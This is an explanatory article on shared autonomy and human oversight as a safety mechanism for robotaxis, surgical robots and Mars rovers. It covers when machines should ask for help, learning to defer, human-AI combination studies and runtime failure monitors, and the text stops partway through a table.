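# Shared autonomy and human oversight as a safety mechanism for autonomous systems in the open world

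## What semi-autonomous systems are and why the open world is hard for them

A semi-autonomous system is a machine that can operate alone under some conditions but may need a person's help to reach its goal. Zilberstein (2015) proposed this definition in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* and argued that it covers many machines then being developed as "autonomous". Driverless taxis, some surgical robots and Mars rovers are examples. Engineers use the term shared autonomy for any arrangement in which a human and a machine divide decisions or control within one task. They often rely on shared autonomy for safety, with the machine handling what its designers prepared it for and a person handling the rest. Whether the person makes the system safer depends a good deal on the details of the arrangement, which differ between fields.

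On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who remotely gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. The question was "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. This preliminary account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

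The TSolution One, formerly Robodoc, is a surgical robot that mills the thigh and shin bones to fit an artificial knee, following a three-dimensional plan that the surgeon has prepared from a CT scan. Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017) reported in *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* that the robot could not tell one type of tissue from another. The surgeon therefore had to move soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the robot with its override button.

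Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, too far for anyone to steer a rover live. For 28 years, human planners have studied the terrain and sent each rover a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints that an AI model had chosen from orbital images and slope data. Engineers first ran the commands through a software replica of the rover, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Between waypoints, the rover's navigation software steers around obstacles, but it works only from the rover's viewpoint and cannot plan far ahead. A driving mistake can strand a rover permanently. The earlier rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First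 AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

The Austin car signalled its uncertainty and received a wrong answer. The knee robot cannot detect soft tissue, so the surgeon has to notice any danger there without a warning from the robot. The people who oversee a Mars rover do most of their work before it drives.

### The open world

All three machines work in an open world, where nobody can fully list or model the possible situations before deployment. In a fenced factory welding cell, by contrast, the same part arrives in the same place each time, and engineers can write down nearly everything that might go wrong. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, observed that researchers generally consider autonomy solved for repetitive tasks in fixed, simple environments, while changing real-world environments remained extremely hard.

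Openness comes in degrees, and engineers can reduce it. Before the knee robot cuts, the surgical team fixes the patient's leg rigidly to the machine and marks reference points on the bone, so the robot works on a known shape in a known position. The soft tissue around the bone is still not fully predictable. Engineers can control much less on a city street. Zilberstein repeats a 2012 example from Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving car project, in which a car may ignore a plastic bag blowing across the road but must not ignore a police officer signalling traffic to stop. A designer can name both in advance, but the car has to recognize each in its many forms, in any light and next to anything else on the road.

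Testing helps least with the rarest situations. If a dangerous combination of events occurs at random an average of once in a million trips, a fleet that completes a million test trips has a 37 percent chance of never encountering it, and three million trips still leave a 5 percent chance. The open world contains a great many such combinations, so a fleet may encounter one or another fairly often even though its engineers have seen hardly any of them twice. Simulation covers some of these combinations, but only those that somebody thought to simulate or that the simulator can generate.

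Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, warns that machines may also behave unexpectedly when moved from simulation to a physical setting. Rueß adds that current safety engineering covers deterministic systems in well-defined settings and usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, as with aircraft autopilots. In the open world, the setting is no longer well defined, so the operator has to cope with situations that neither they nor the engineers foresaw.

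School buses have proved difficult even though they are common and foreseen. Waymo announced a software recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the update by mid-November. On 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus violations had come after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator has not yet determined the causes. Faulty software may not explain all of the violations. In the incident of 12 January, which also came after the update, the car stopped as it should have, but a person gave the wrong answer.

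### Planning with and without a human in the model

Researchers often describe a machine's choices with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting when outcomes are uncertain. In the version that Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, use, the model has a finite set of states, which are the situations the machine can be in, and a finite set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. A reward scores each action in each state, and a discount factor, γ, can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the chances depend only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A solution is a policy, written π, which assigns an action to every state. The value of being in state s under a policy is

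V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′)

or, in words, the reward now plus the average value of the states that may come next, weighted by how likely each one is.

In an example from Mahmud and colleagues, a robot can head for a destination worth 100 points, which lies across ice, or for one worth 10 points over normal ground. On ice, the robot will probably slide into water. If the probability of this is 95 percent, a fall ends the trip with no points, and there is no discounting, then the icy route is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, and the best policy is to head for the destination worth 10. If the probability of a fall is only 80 percent, the icy route is worth 20 points, and the best policy is to cross the ice, even though the robot is lost four times in five. To prevent this, the designer has to forbid the water, as Mahmud and colleagues do, or attach a large penalty to it. The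 open world causes a deeper problem, because somebody has to list the model's states. If snow can hide the ice and the model has no state for hidden ice, the policy cannot account for it.

Suppose next that a human expert can take over and cross the ice safely. Whether this changes the robot's plan depends on which of Zilberstein's two types of semi-autonomous system it is. A type I system plans as if it were the only actor in the world, so it would still go for the 10 points. A type II system accounts for possible human actions and the uncertainty about them when it plans, so it can drive to the edge of the ice, call for the expert and collect 100 points.

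Zilberstein's examples of type I systems are the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Curiosity rover. A Roomba may finish one floor, but its plan does not include the possibility that someone could carry it upstairs. When Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a "safe mode", reports to Earth and waits while engineers work out a new plan. It is built to wait for people, but its planner does not model what they might do. A type II Roomba could simply text its owner a request to move it to the second floor and then wait.

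Zilberstein lists three ways a person can help, and each changes a different part of the model. A driver may be better than the car at working out the current state of the world. A person can climb stairs, an action the vacuum cleaner lacks. A person may also remove a stuck light bulb without breaking it where a robot would often fail, so the transition probabilities differ. The Austin car needed the first kind of help, to work out the state of the bus's signals.

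The people included in a plan may respond late, make mistakes or improve with practice, and Zilberstein points out that no complete operational model of human cognition exists to predict any of this. A car that treats every human reply as certain has a cruder model of its helpers than one that checks the reply against its own cameras. Type II planning therefore does not guarantee safety. Zilberstein calls a type II system "strong" only if it stays safe even while the human delays. This includes avoiding dead ends, which are states from which even human help cannot rescue the task.

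### Who decides, who acts and who can stop the action

The oldest term for human involvement in autonomous systems is supervisory control. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces it to Ferrell and Sheridan, who proposed it for settings where direct control was not feasible, for instance because of long signal delays. Shared control appeared in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for systems that inferred the operator's intended task from the control inputs and adjusted the motion to suit it. Shared autonomy came nearly twenty years later, with a German experiment in space robotics. Authors have since used shared control and shared autonomy interchangeably, including Hagenow and colleagues in their survey of 195 papers. It is clearer to use shared autonomy as the general term and shared control for cases where human and machine shape the same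 motion at the same time.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who acts | Who can stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control | The human sets goals; the machine chooses the steps | The machine | The human, if the communication link is fast enough |
| Shared control | Both, continuously | Both, in one motion | Usually the human; the machine may also limit the motion |
| Mixed initiative | Whichever side takes the initiative at that stage | The side that has taken control | Either side, by taking control back |
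| Human in the loop | The human, case by case | The machine, after a human decision | The human, by withholding approval |
| Human on the loop | The machine | The machine | The human, by stepping in quickly enough |
| Human out of the loop | The machine | The machine | Nobody, while the action lasts |

Safety depends heavily on what happens when the person does nothing. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval before acting, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless the person intervenes. In the second case, a distracted supervisor has the same effect as one who approves. Waiting can also be dangerous, since a car may have to wait for an answer in a traffic lane.

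These labels describe individual decisions better than whole machines. In Austin, the human was in the loop for one question about the bus and out of the loop for nearly everything else on that trip. The surgeon approves the knee robot's plan beforehand (in the loop), then watches the milling with an override button within reach (on the loop). Perseverance's engineers check the route before they send it, but once the rover is moving, the signal delay puts them out of the loop.

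### Levels of autonomy

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made a similar point in an influential 2000 paper, which divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function can be automated to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For decisions, they used a ten-step scale. The computer offers no help at the bottom of the scale. Around the middle, it acts only if the human approves, and one step higher it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. At the top, it acts without regard to the human. *The robotic PIANO*, a recent review of robotic surgery, uses the same four functions. They also fit the Austin case, where the remote agent supplied some of the analysis while the car still made the decision and drove.

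Planning researchers use shorter scales. Mahmud and colleagues use four levels: no autonomy, verified autonomy (a human must approve the action), supervised autonomy (a human stands ready to take over) and full autonomy. Their systems choose a level for each action according to their competence, meaning the level expected to give the best result given the human's likely response.

The usual reference for road vehicles is standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road and respond to hazards without waiting for a prompt. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operational design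 domain, which is the roads, weather and speeds it was designed for. The person may stop watching but must take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 system also works within limits, but no driver has to respond, because the system is expected to manage failures and come to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

The machine takes over responsibility from the driver for watching the road at Level 3 and for dealing with failures at Level 4. Level 3 is awkward because the user may be reading when the request to take over comes, and then has to understand the traffic before responding usefully.

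Waymo describes the system in the Austin car as Level 4, and J3016 allows a remote agent to advise a Level 4 system. The level specifies who must respond to keep the vehicle safe, but not how much the vehicle's behaviour depends on what people tell it. Level numbers also mean different things across fields, and even within one field. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) places the TSolution One at Level 3 of a surgical scale, while *Surgery 4.0* counts supervised robotic bone milling as level 4.

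### Reasons for involving a human

The technical reason is that people can supply perception, skills and expert knowledge that the machine lacks, and can step in when one of its many components fails. The legal reason is that rules may require a person regardless of what the machine can do. Zilberstein notes that in 2015 California still required Google's cars to carry a test driver who could take control at any time. The ethical reason, according to Li, is that even experts disagree about whether an action was right in complex work such as surgery, so human experts should make the critical decisions.

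Only the technical reason gives grounds to expect that involving a human will lower the risk. A person can satisfy a legal requirement or take responsibility for a contested judgement without preventing any accidents.

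## When human help lowers risk and when it does not

The technical case for involving a human rests on four premises:

1. The machine would fail in some situations if it acted alone.
2. It can tell which situations these are before the harm occurs.
3. A human would fail less often in those situations.
4. The human's help arrives in time.

If all four premises are true, handing those situations to a human prevents some failures. The total number of failures falls if the human prevents more than they cause in situations the machine would have handled well. When the person has to notice the danger, as with the knee robot, the second premise depends on human attention instead.

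Hardly anyone disputes that machines sometimes fail in the open world, but the other premises need evidence for each system. Zilberstein's three human advantages (better observation, extra actions and greater skill) are reasons to think a human would do better, but some are more dependable than others. Extra actions are the clearest case, since a vacuum cleaner that cannot climb stairs is certain to fail without help, and a person who succeeds even half the time is an improvement. Better observation depends on what the person can see. A driver can look around, while a remote agent with only the car's camera images can interpret them better than the software but sees nothing more. Skill depends on who helps. The ice-crossing example from Mahmud and colleagues includes both experts and apprentices, and the apprentices do no better on ice than the robot.

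Lack of time can cancel any of these advantages. Zilberstein cites research on cars that meet an unexpected object in the road and need information from the driver. If the driver has too little time, they are unlikely to understand the scene well enough to make an informed decision. So someone who usually drives better than the car may do worse than it with two seconds' notice.

### When to ask

Let p be the chance that the machine fails if it acts alone, and q the chance of failure if it gets help. Let L be the loss from a failure and c the cost of the help, including delay. The expected loss is pL without help and qL + c with it, so the machine should ask when

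pL > qL + c, or p > q + c/L

Suppose a failure causes a loss of 1,000 units and a request for help causes a loss of 10, so c/L is 0.01. If the human fails in 5 percent of such situations, the machine should ask for help when its own chance of failure exceeds 6 percent. If the human fails in 30 percent of them, the threshold rises to 31 percent.

When L is much larger than c, the last term is close to zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the person or the system is more likely to fail. High stakes are therefore not a sufficient reason to involve a person. If the person is more likely to fail than the system (q > p), asking becomes more harmful as the stakes rise.

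The cost c covers the operator's time, the interruption and the inconvenience of waiting. If waiting makes an accident more likely, the added danger belongs in q. The formula assumes that a failure is equally bad whoever causes it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule, which passes a case to an expert when the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests a cost for consulting an expert of the same form as qL + c, with one term for the expert's errors and one fixed term.

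Both works belong to a field called learning to defer, which studies how classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, can learn which inputs to leave to an expert. The field grew out of a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer, or "reject" an input. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection, the classifier should reject whenever the probability that its most likely answer is wrong exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories, positive and negative, and a rejection penalty of 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" if the probability of that category is above 80 percent, answers "negative" if it is below 20 percent, and rejects anything in between. With two categories, c has to be below 0.5, because a random guess has an average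 penalty of 0.5.

Chow's rule is the asking rule with L = 1 and q = 0. It leaves out what happens to an input after the classifier rejects it. This is reasonable if a rejected sample goes to a nearly perfect laboratory test, but in a car the rule would call for a human even when the human was more likely to fail than the software. Planning researchers have made a similar simplification. Mahmud and colleagues criticise their own earlier model for treating the human as perfectly consistent and safe.

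In practice, designers have only estimates of p and q. Chow's rule gives the best result if the classifier's confidence scores are true probabilities. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that the rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimated from data, and prefer to set the threshold from the classifier's measured rates of true and false positives. This works for situations like those in the data, but the open world also produces unfamiliar ones, and models often do badly on these.

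The human's error rate also changes, sometimes within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.74 percent of the cancer-free cases in the early morning but only 71.70 percent in the late morning. A program that wrongly flagged 22 percent of cancer-free cases would have raised more false alarms than the radiologists early in the morning and fewer a few hours later. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts how often it defers to the expert. It outperformed standard methods in three tasks, though with simulated experts. Such a system can learn about the expert only from the cases it hands over, and only if somebody later checks the answers.

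### A worked count of failures

In an invented example, a machine meets 1,000,000 situations and would fail in 2,000 of them if it acted alone. It asks a human for help in 70 percent of those 2,000, or 1,400. The human errs in 5 percent of the 1,400, which leaves 70 failures. The machine does not ask for help in the other 600 and fails in all of them, so 670 of the original 2,000 failures remain.

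The machine also flags 1 percent of the 998,000 safe situations, or 9,980. The human mishandles 0.5 percent of those, adding about 50 failures that would not have happened without the human. The total is about 720 failures, a reduction of 64 percent.

The machine makes 11,380 requests, of which only 12 percent concern real danger. For a flagged situation, p is therefore about 12.3 percent and q is about 1.1 percent (120 failures in 11,380 requests). By the asking rule, the requests are worthwhile if the burden of each is less than about 11 percent of the loss from a failure.

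| Version of the example | Dangerous situations missed | Human errors in flagged dangerous situations | Safe situations spoiled | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 600 | 70 | 50 | 720 |
| The human never errs | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| The machine flags 90% of dangerous situations | 200 | 90 | 50 | 340 |
| The machine flags 90% of dangerous and 10% of safe situations | 200 | 90 | 500 | 790 |

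Most failures in this example come from missed detection. Even a perfect operator would leave 600 failures, because the system does not detect those cases and so never asks for help. Better operator training could prevent at most 120 failures, while improving detection to 90 percent would prevent 380.

Whether that improvement lowers risk overall depends on how the designers achieve it. The easiest way to catch more dangerous situations is to make the machine ask for help more readily, which also produces more false alarms. If it flags 10 percent of the safe situations as a result, the total rises to about 790, worse than before, and the operators have to answer nine times as many requests. In the original version, with 70 percent detection, the human would do more harm than good once the machine flagged more than about 27 percent of the safe situations. These figures rest on the optimistic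 assumption that the operators' error rates stay the same however many requests they receive.

### When human and machine make the same mistakes

The 5 percent error rate in the example has to be the human's error rate in situations where the machine fails, which may be much higher than the human's average over all situations. For the same reason, multiplying the two overall failure rates usually gives the wrong probability that both will fail.

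Suppose the machine fails in 5 percent of situations and the human in 4 percent. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.2 percent of situations. But suppose all these failures occur in dense fog, which is present in 10 percent of situations, and that in fog the machine fails 50 percent of the time and the human 40 percent. The overall rates are still 5 and 4 percent. Even if the failures are independent of each other within fog, both fail in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 percent of situations, ten times the first estimate.

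Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the general formula for breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious features on a mammogram and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. The chance that both miss a cancer is

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the human. In the fog example it is 1.8 percentage points. It is negative when each tends to do well on the cases the other finds hard, and the true risk is then lower than the product. Strigini and colleagues point out that software that is especially good at finding the cancers readers most often miss could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others.

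The formula holds only if the software's output does not affect whether the reader detects the cancer. A reader who sees the software's marks first may look less carefully at the unmarked areas. Strigini and colleagues therefore proposed a second model, which uses separate human failure rates for cases where the software succeeds and cases where it fails. A reader can limit the software's influence by examining the films before looking at the marks.

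*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on assurance for AI-written software, cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams working independently also made correlated errors, which a model by Eckhardt and Lee attributes to inputs that are hard for everyone. It concludes that a particular human's independence from a particular machine must be measured, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy it. A dirty lens, for example, could mislead both a car and a remote agent who relies on its cameras. If shared difficulties raised the human error rate in the worked example from 5 to 30 percent of the flagged dangerous situations, the total would rise from 720 failures to about 1,070.

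### Experiments with humans and AI

The largest body of experimental evidence comes from tasks done on computers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

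The combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A trial showing that surgeons do better with a robot than without it would therefore not show that the surgeon makes the robot safer. Showing that would require comparing the surgeon and robot together with the robot alone, which is often impossible for practical or ethical reasons.

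When humans were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a human made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments found both patterns with the same design. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both in classifying pictures of birds and in spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. On the reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the combination 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

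*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss was not present in the 2022–23 studies alone. It returned in a larger follow-up by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. The follow-up collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human–AI combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results allowed a comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone, and there the combinations did worse (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Results were better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and does not establish the cause.

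*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), a reply to the 2024 analysis, attributes some of the loss to the design of the experiments. It re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Results tended to be negative without feedback (g = −0.17) and positive with it (g = 0.12), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The question matters for remote operators, who may never learn what happened after they gave an answer.

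*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a system closer to a machine that asks for help. The system used the answers of an AI model, GPT-5-mini, unless confidence scores favoured the human answer. The questions ranged from general knowledge to detecting deception. The AI was right on 68.9 percent of them, and the majority answer of the human raters was right on 49.9 percent. Combining the two raised the score only to 69.3 percent. The gain was small because the humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and because the AI's confidence was too similar for right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

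Higher average accuracy can also hide weaker human oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35,613 judgements collected from 416 people. With the kinds of AI assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

The effect sizes in the 2024 analysis do not carry over directly to cars, surgical robots or rovers. About 85 percent of its results came from tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, and in more than 95 percent of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A driverless car acts by itself, requests help in a small share of situations, and cannot use a correct answer that arrives too late. The analysis also left out tasks that either the human or the AI could not do alone, so it does not cover cases where a person does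 something the machine cannot.

The importance of relative ability probably carries over, because it follows from comparing p with q. As a machine improves, a person who must approve its every action is more likely to make the outcome worse, but a person who handles only the situations the machine cannot manage may remain useful. Average accuracy is also a poor basis for deciding whether to include a human when a few errors cause most of the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including a human may be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the human reduces the number of rare but very harmful errors.

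## How a machine recognises that it needs help

In the worked example, 600 of the 720 remaining failures happened because the machine never asked for help. The rule for asking depends on p, the chance that the machine will fail if it acts alone. No instrument measures p directly, so engineers have to estimate it from what the machine can observe about its surroundings, its own software and its past runs.

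### Five warning signals

The simplest check compares variables such as position, speed, rainfall and road type with the limits of the operational design domain, which engineers wrote down in advance. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which examines automated trucks driving between freight hubs, treats exits from the domain as inevitable in an open setting. When a truck leaves the domain, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The check fails if the truck misreads a variable, for instance by underestimating the rain. It also misses whatever the limits leave out, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that these domains are necessarily approximations of real conditions. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a Chinese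 traffic sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign missing from the training data would be inside the domain, so the check would raise no alarm.

Sensors that measure the same thing can check each other. If the radar puts the next car at 40 metres and the camera software puts it at 55, at least one is wrong. Engineers can set the tolerated gap from each sensor's known measurement error. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because the same conditions can mislead both sensors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds that cross-checking is difficult for complex vision tasks, which have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. For example, radar cannot tell whether a school bus's red lights are flashing.

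A third signal is the model's own uncertainty. The machine can ask for help when its confidence in its best answer is too low, as in Chow's rule, or when its confidence is spread over many answers (high entropy). Designers usually set the threshold using examples that the network was not trained on. For a robot that generates movements, they can sample several movements and measure how much they differ. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) points out that this can produce false alarms, since there are many good ways to grasp a cup. It is more dangerous when the network is confident but wrong, because the machine then doesn't ask for help.

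Novelty detectors measure how far an input is from the training data, often by using the network's internal encoding of the input. They flag inputs beyond a threshold distance, set so that nearly all ordinary examples fall within it. But networks handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones, so novelty is only a rough guide to error.

The most direct approach is to train a second program to predict failure from examples of the machine's successes and failures. Designers can then set its alarm threshold according to how many false alarms operators will tolerate. Such a program may miss kinds of failure missing from its examples, and the examples take a lot of work to prepare. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers had to check robot runs frame by frame to mark when each one first went wrong.

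*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compares novelty detection with failure prediction on a network that draws lane maps from camera images. Each monitor's score is the chance that it rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best novelty detector scored 0.729. A failure predictor scored 0.780 using the network's internal data and 0.825 using only its finished maps. For a network that plans a car's path, the scores were 0.868 with internal data and 0.924 with only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. This last comparison is partly circular, because the planned path was also used to define failure. But with other definitions of failure, adding the internal data still did not clearly improve prediction.

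### Conformal prediction

All of these scores need a threshold, and a confidence of 90 percent means little if the model is overconfident. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from the model's performance on examples with known answers. For a robot choosing among several possible actions, it works as follows:

1. Collect N calibration examples that the model did not train on. Score each one as 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly.
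2. Choose a tolerated error rate, ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q̂.
3. In a new situation, keep every action whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂. These actions form the prediction set.
4. If the set holds exactly one action, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

The method guarantees that

P(the right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

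Suppose a designer has nine calibration examples, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and tolerates an error rate of 0.2. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q̂ is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, and the robot's set includes every action with a confidence of at least 0.30. Somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. If its confidence is 0.50 for the plastic bowl, 0.35 for the metal one and 0.15 for anything else, both bowls are in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If its confidence is 0.85 for the plastic bowl, only that bowl is in the set and the robot goes ahead without asking.

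The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If the new situation is drawn from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score, in which case the right action is in the set. The argument does not require the model's confidence to be accurate, although a poor model produces larger sets and more questions.

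However, the 80 percent is an average over all situations. If 5 percent of a robot's tasks take place in bad light, the robot could get all of them wrong and still meet the target.

### KnowNo and its successors

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo ("know when you don't know"), an early application of conformal prediction to robots. A large language model proposed four possible next steps, the program added "an option not listed here", and conformal prediction selected the plausible ones. The researchers used 400 calibration examples and tightened the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99 percent of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

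The researchers tested KnowNo in simulation and on real robots. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75 percent. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed ambiguous instructions, including one about a bowl, with a target of 85 percent. The comparison method, Simple Set, added options in order of confidence until their total confidence passed a cutoff. The researchers tuned this cutoff to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

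| Experiment and method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still needed help at least once in 92 percent of trials in the sorting task. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, so the kitchen robot chose the right plan in 87 percent of trials but completed the task in only 76 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

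The guarantee also does not establish how reliable the robot is when it acts without asking for help. The kitchen robot acted without help in 33 percent of trials and had the wrong plan in 13 percent of all trials. If every wrong plan occurred in a trial without help, the robot was wrong in 39 percent of those trials. The true figure may be much lower, but an overall success rate cannot rule out 39 percent.

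Later work tried to reduce the number of questions or drop some of the assumptions. *Introspective Planning* gives the language model a store of reasoning examples so that its uncertainty better matches the ambiguity of the instruction. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the model to produce smaller prediction sets, which substantially reduced how often it asked for help.

Yuan and colleagues dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. Their system samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and uses a vision-language model to judge which outcomes fit the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. If one movement is left in the prediction set, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to correct the arm's movements by remote control, because answering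 a question does not help a robot that lacks the skill.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for requesting help by how often whole tasks fail. Their program estimates how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do, and requests help when the estimate exceeds the threshold. They run complete practice tasks at each candidate threshold and count the failures. Suppose the target failure rate is 20 percent and 10 of 100 practice runs fail. A robot with a true failure rate of 20 percent would fail 10 or fewer times in 100 runs only about 0.6 percent of the time, so the threshold is probably safe. Liu and colleagues require stronger evidence when they test more thresholds, and choose the passing threshold that produces the fewest requests for help.

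In simulated tests with one robot model, average success rose from 62.8 percent without help to 72.0 percent with help at 49.0 percent of decision points. Asking equally often at random moments gave only 65.5 percent, so most of the gain came from choosing the right moments. Triggers based on visual distance or action entropy asked for help more often and did worse. Across three models and four sets of tasks, the system met its target in 11 of 12 cases, though the targets were modest. On the longest tasks, the first model asked for help at 66.3 percent of decision points and succeeded in 42.7 percent of runs. The "expert" providing the help was another trained program.

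### How many failures monitors miss

Other monitors watch a run in progress and try to predict failure early enough for someone to step in. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested one on five robot tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The monitor raises an alarm only when the camera images are unfamiliar and the robot's planned movements are also highly uncertain. The thresholds came from 10 to 50 successful runs per task, because causing failures on purpose could damage the robot.

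In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for three driving networks in a simulator. It reads each network's internal data and warns of collisions, traffic violations and route deviations up to two seconds ahead. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) used recordings of real driving, with 308 takeovers, to predict when drivers would take over from an assistance system. *BATON* (2026) also used recordings of real driving to predict takeovers, and allowed one false alarm per hour.

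| Test | False alarms | Failures or takeovers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Five robot tasks, sensitive thresholds | 35% of successful runs | 9% |
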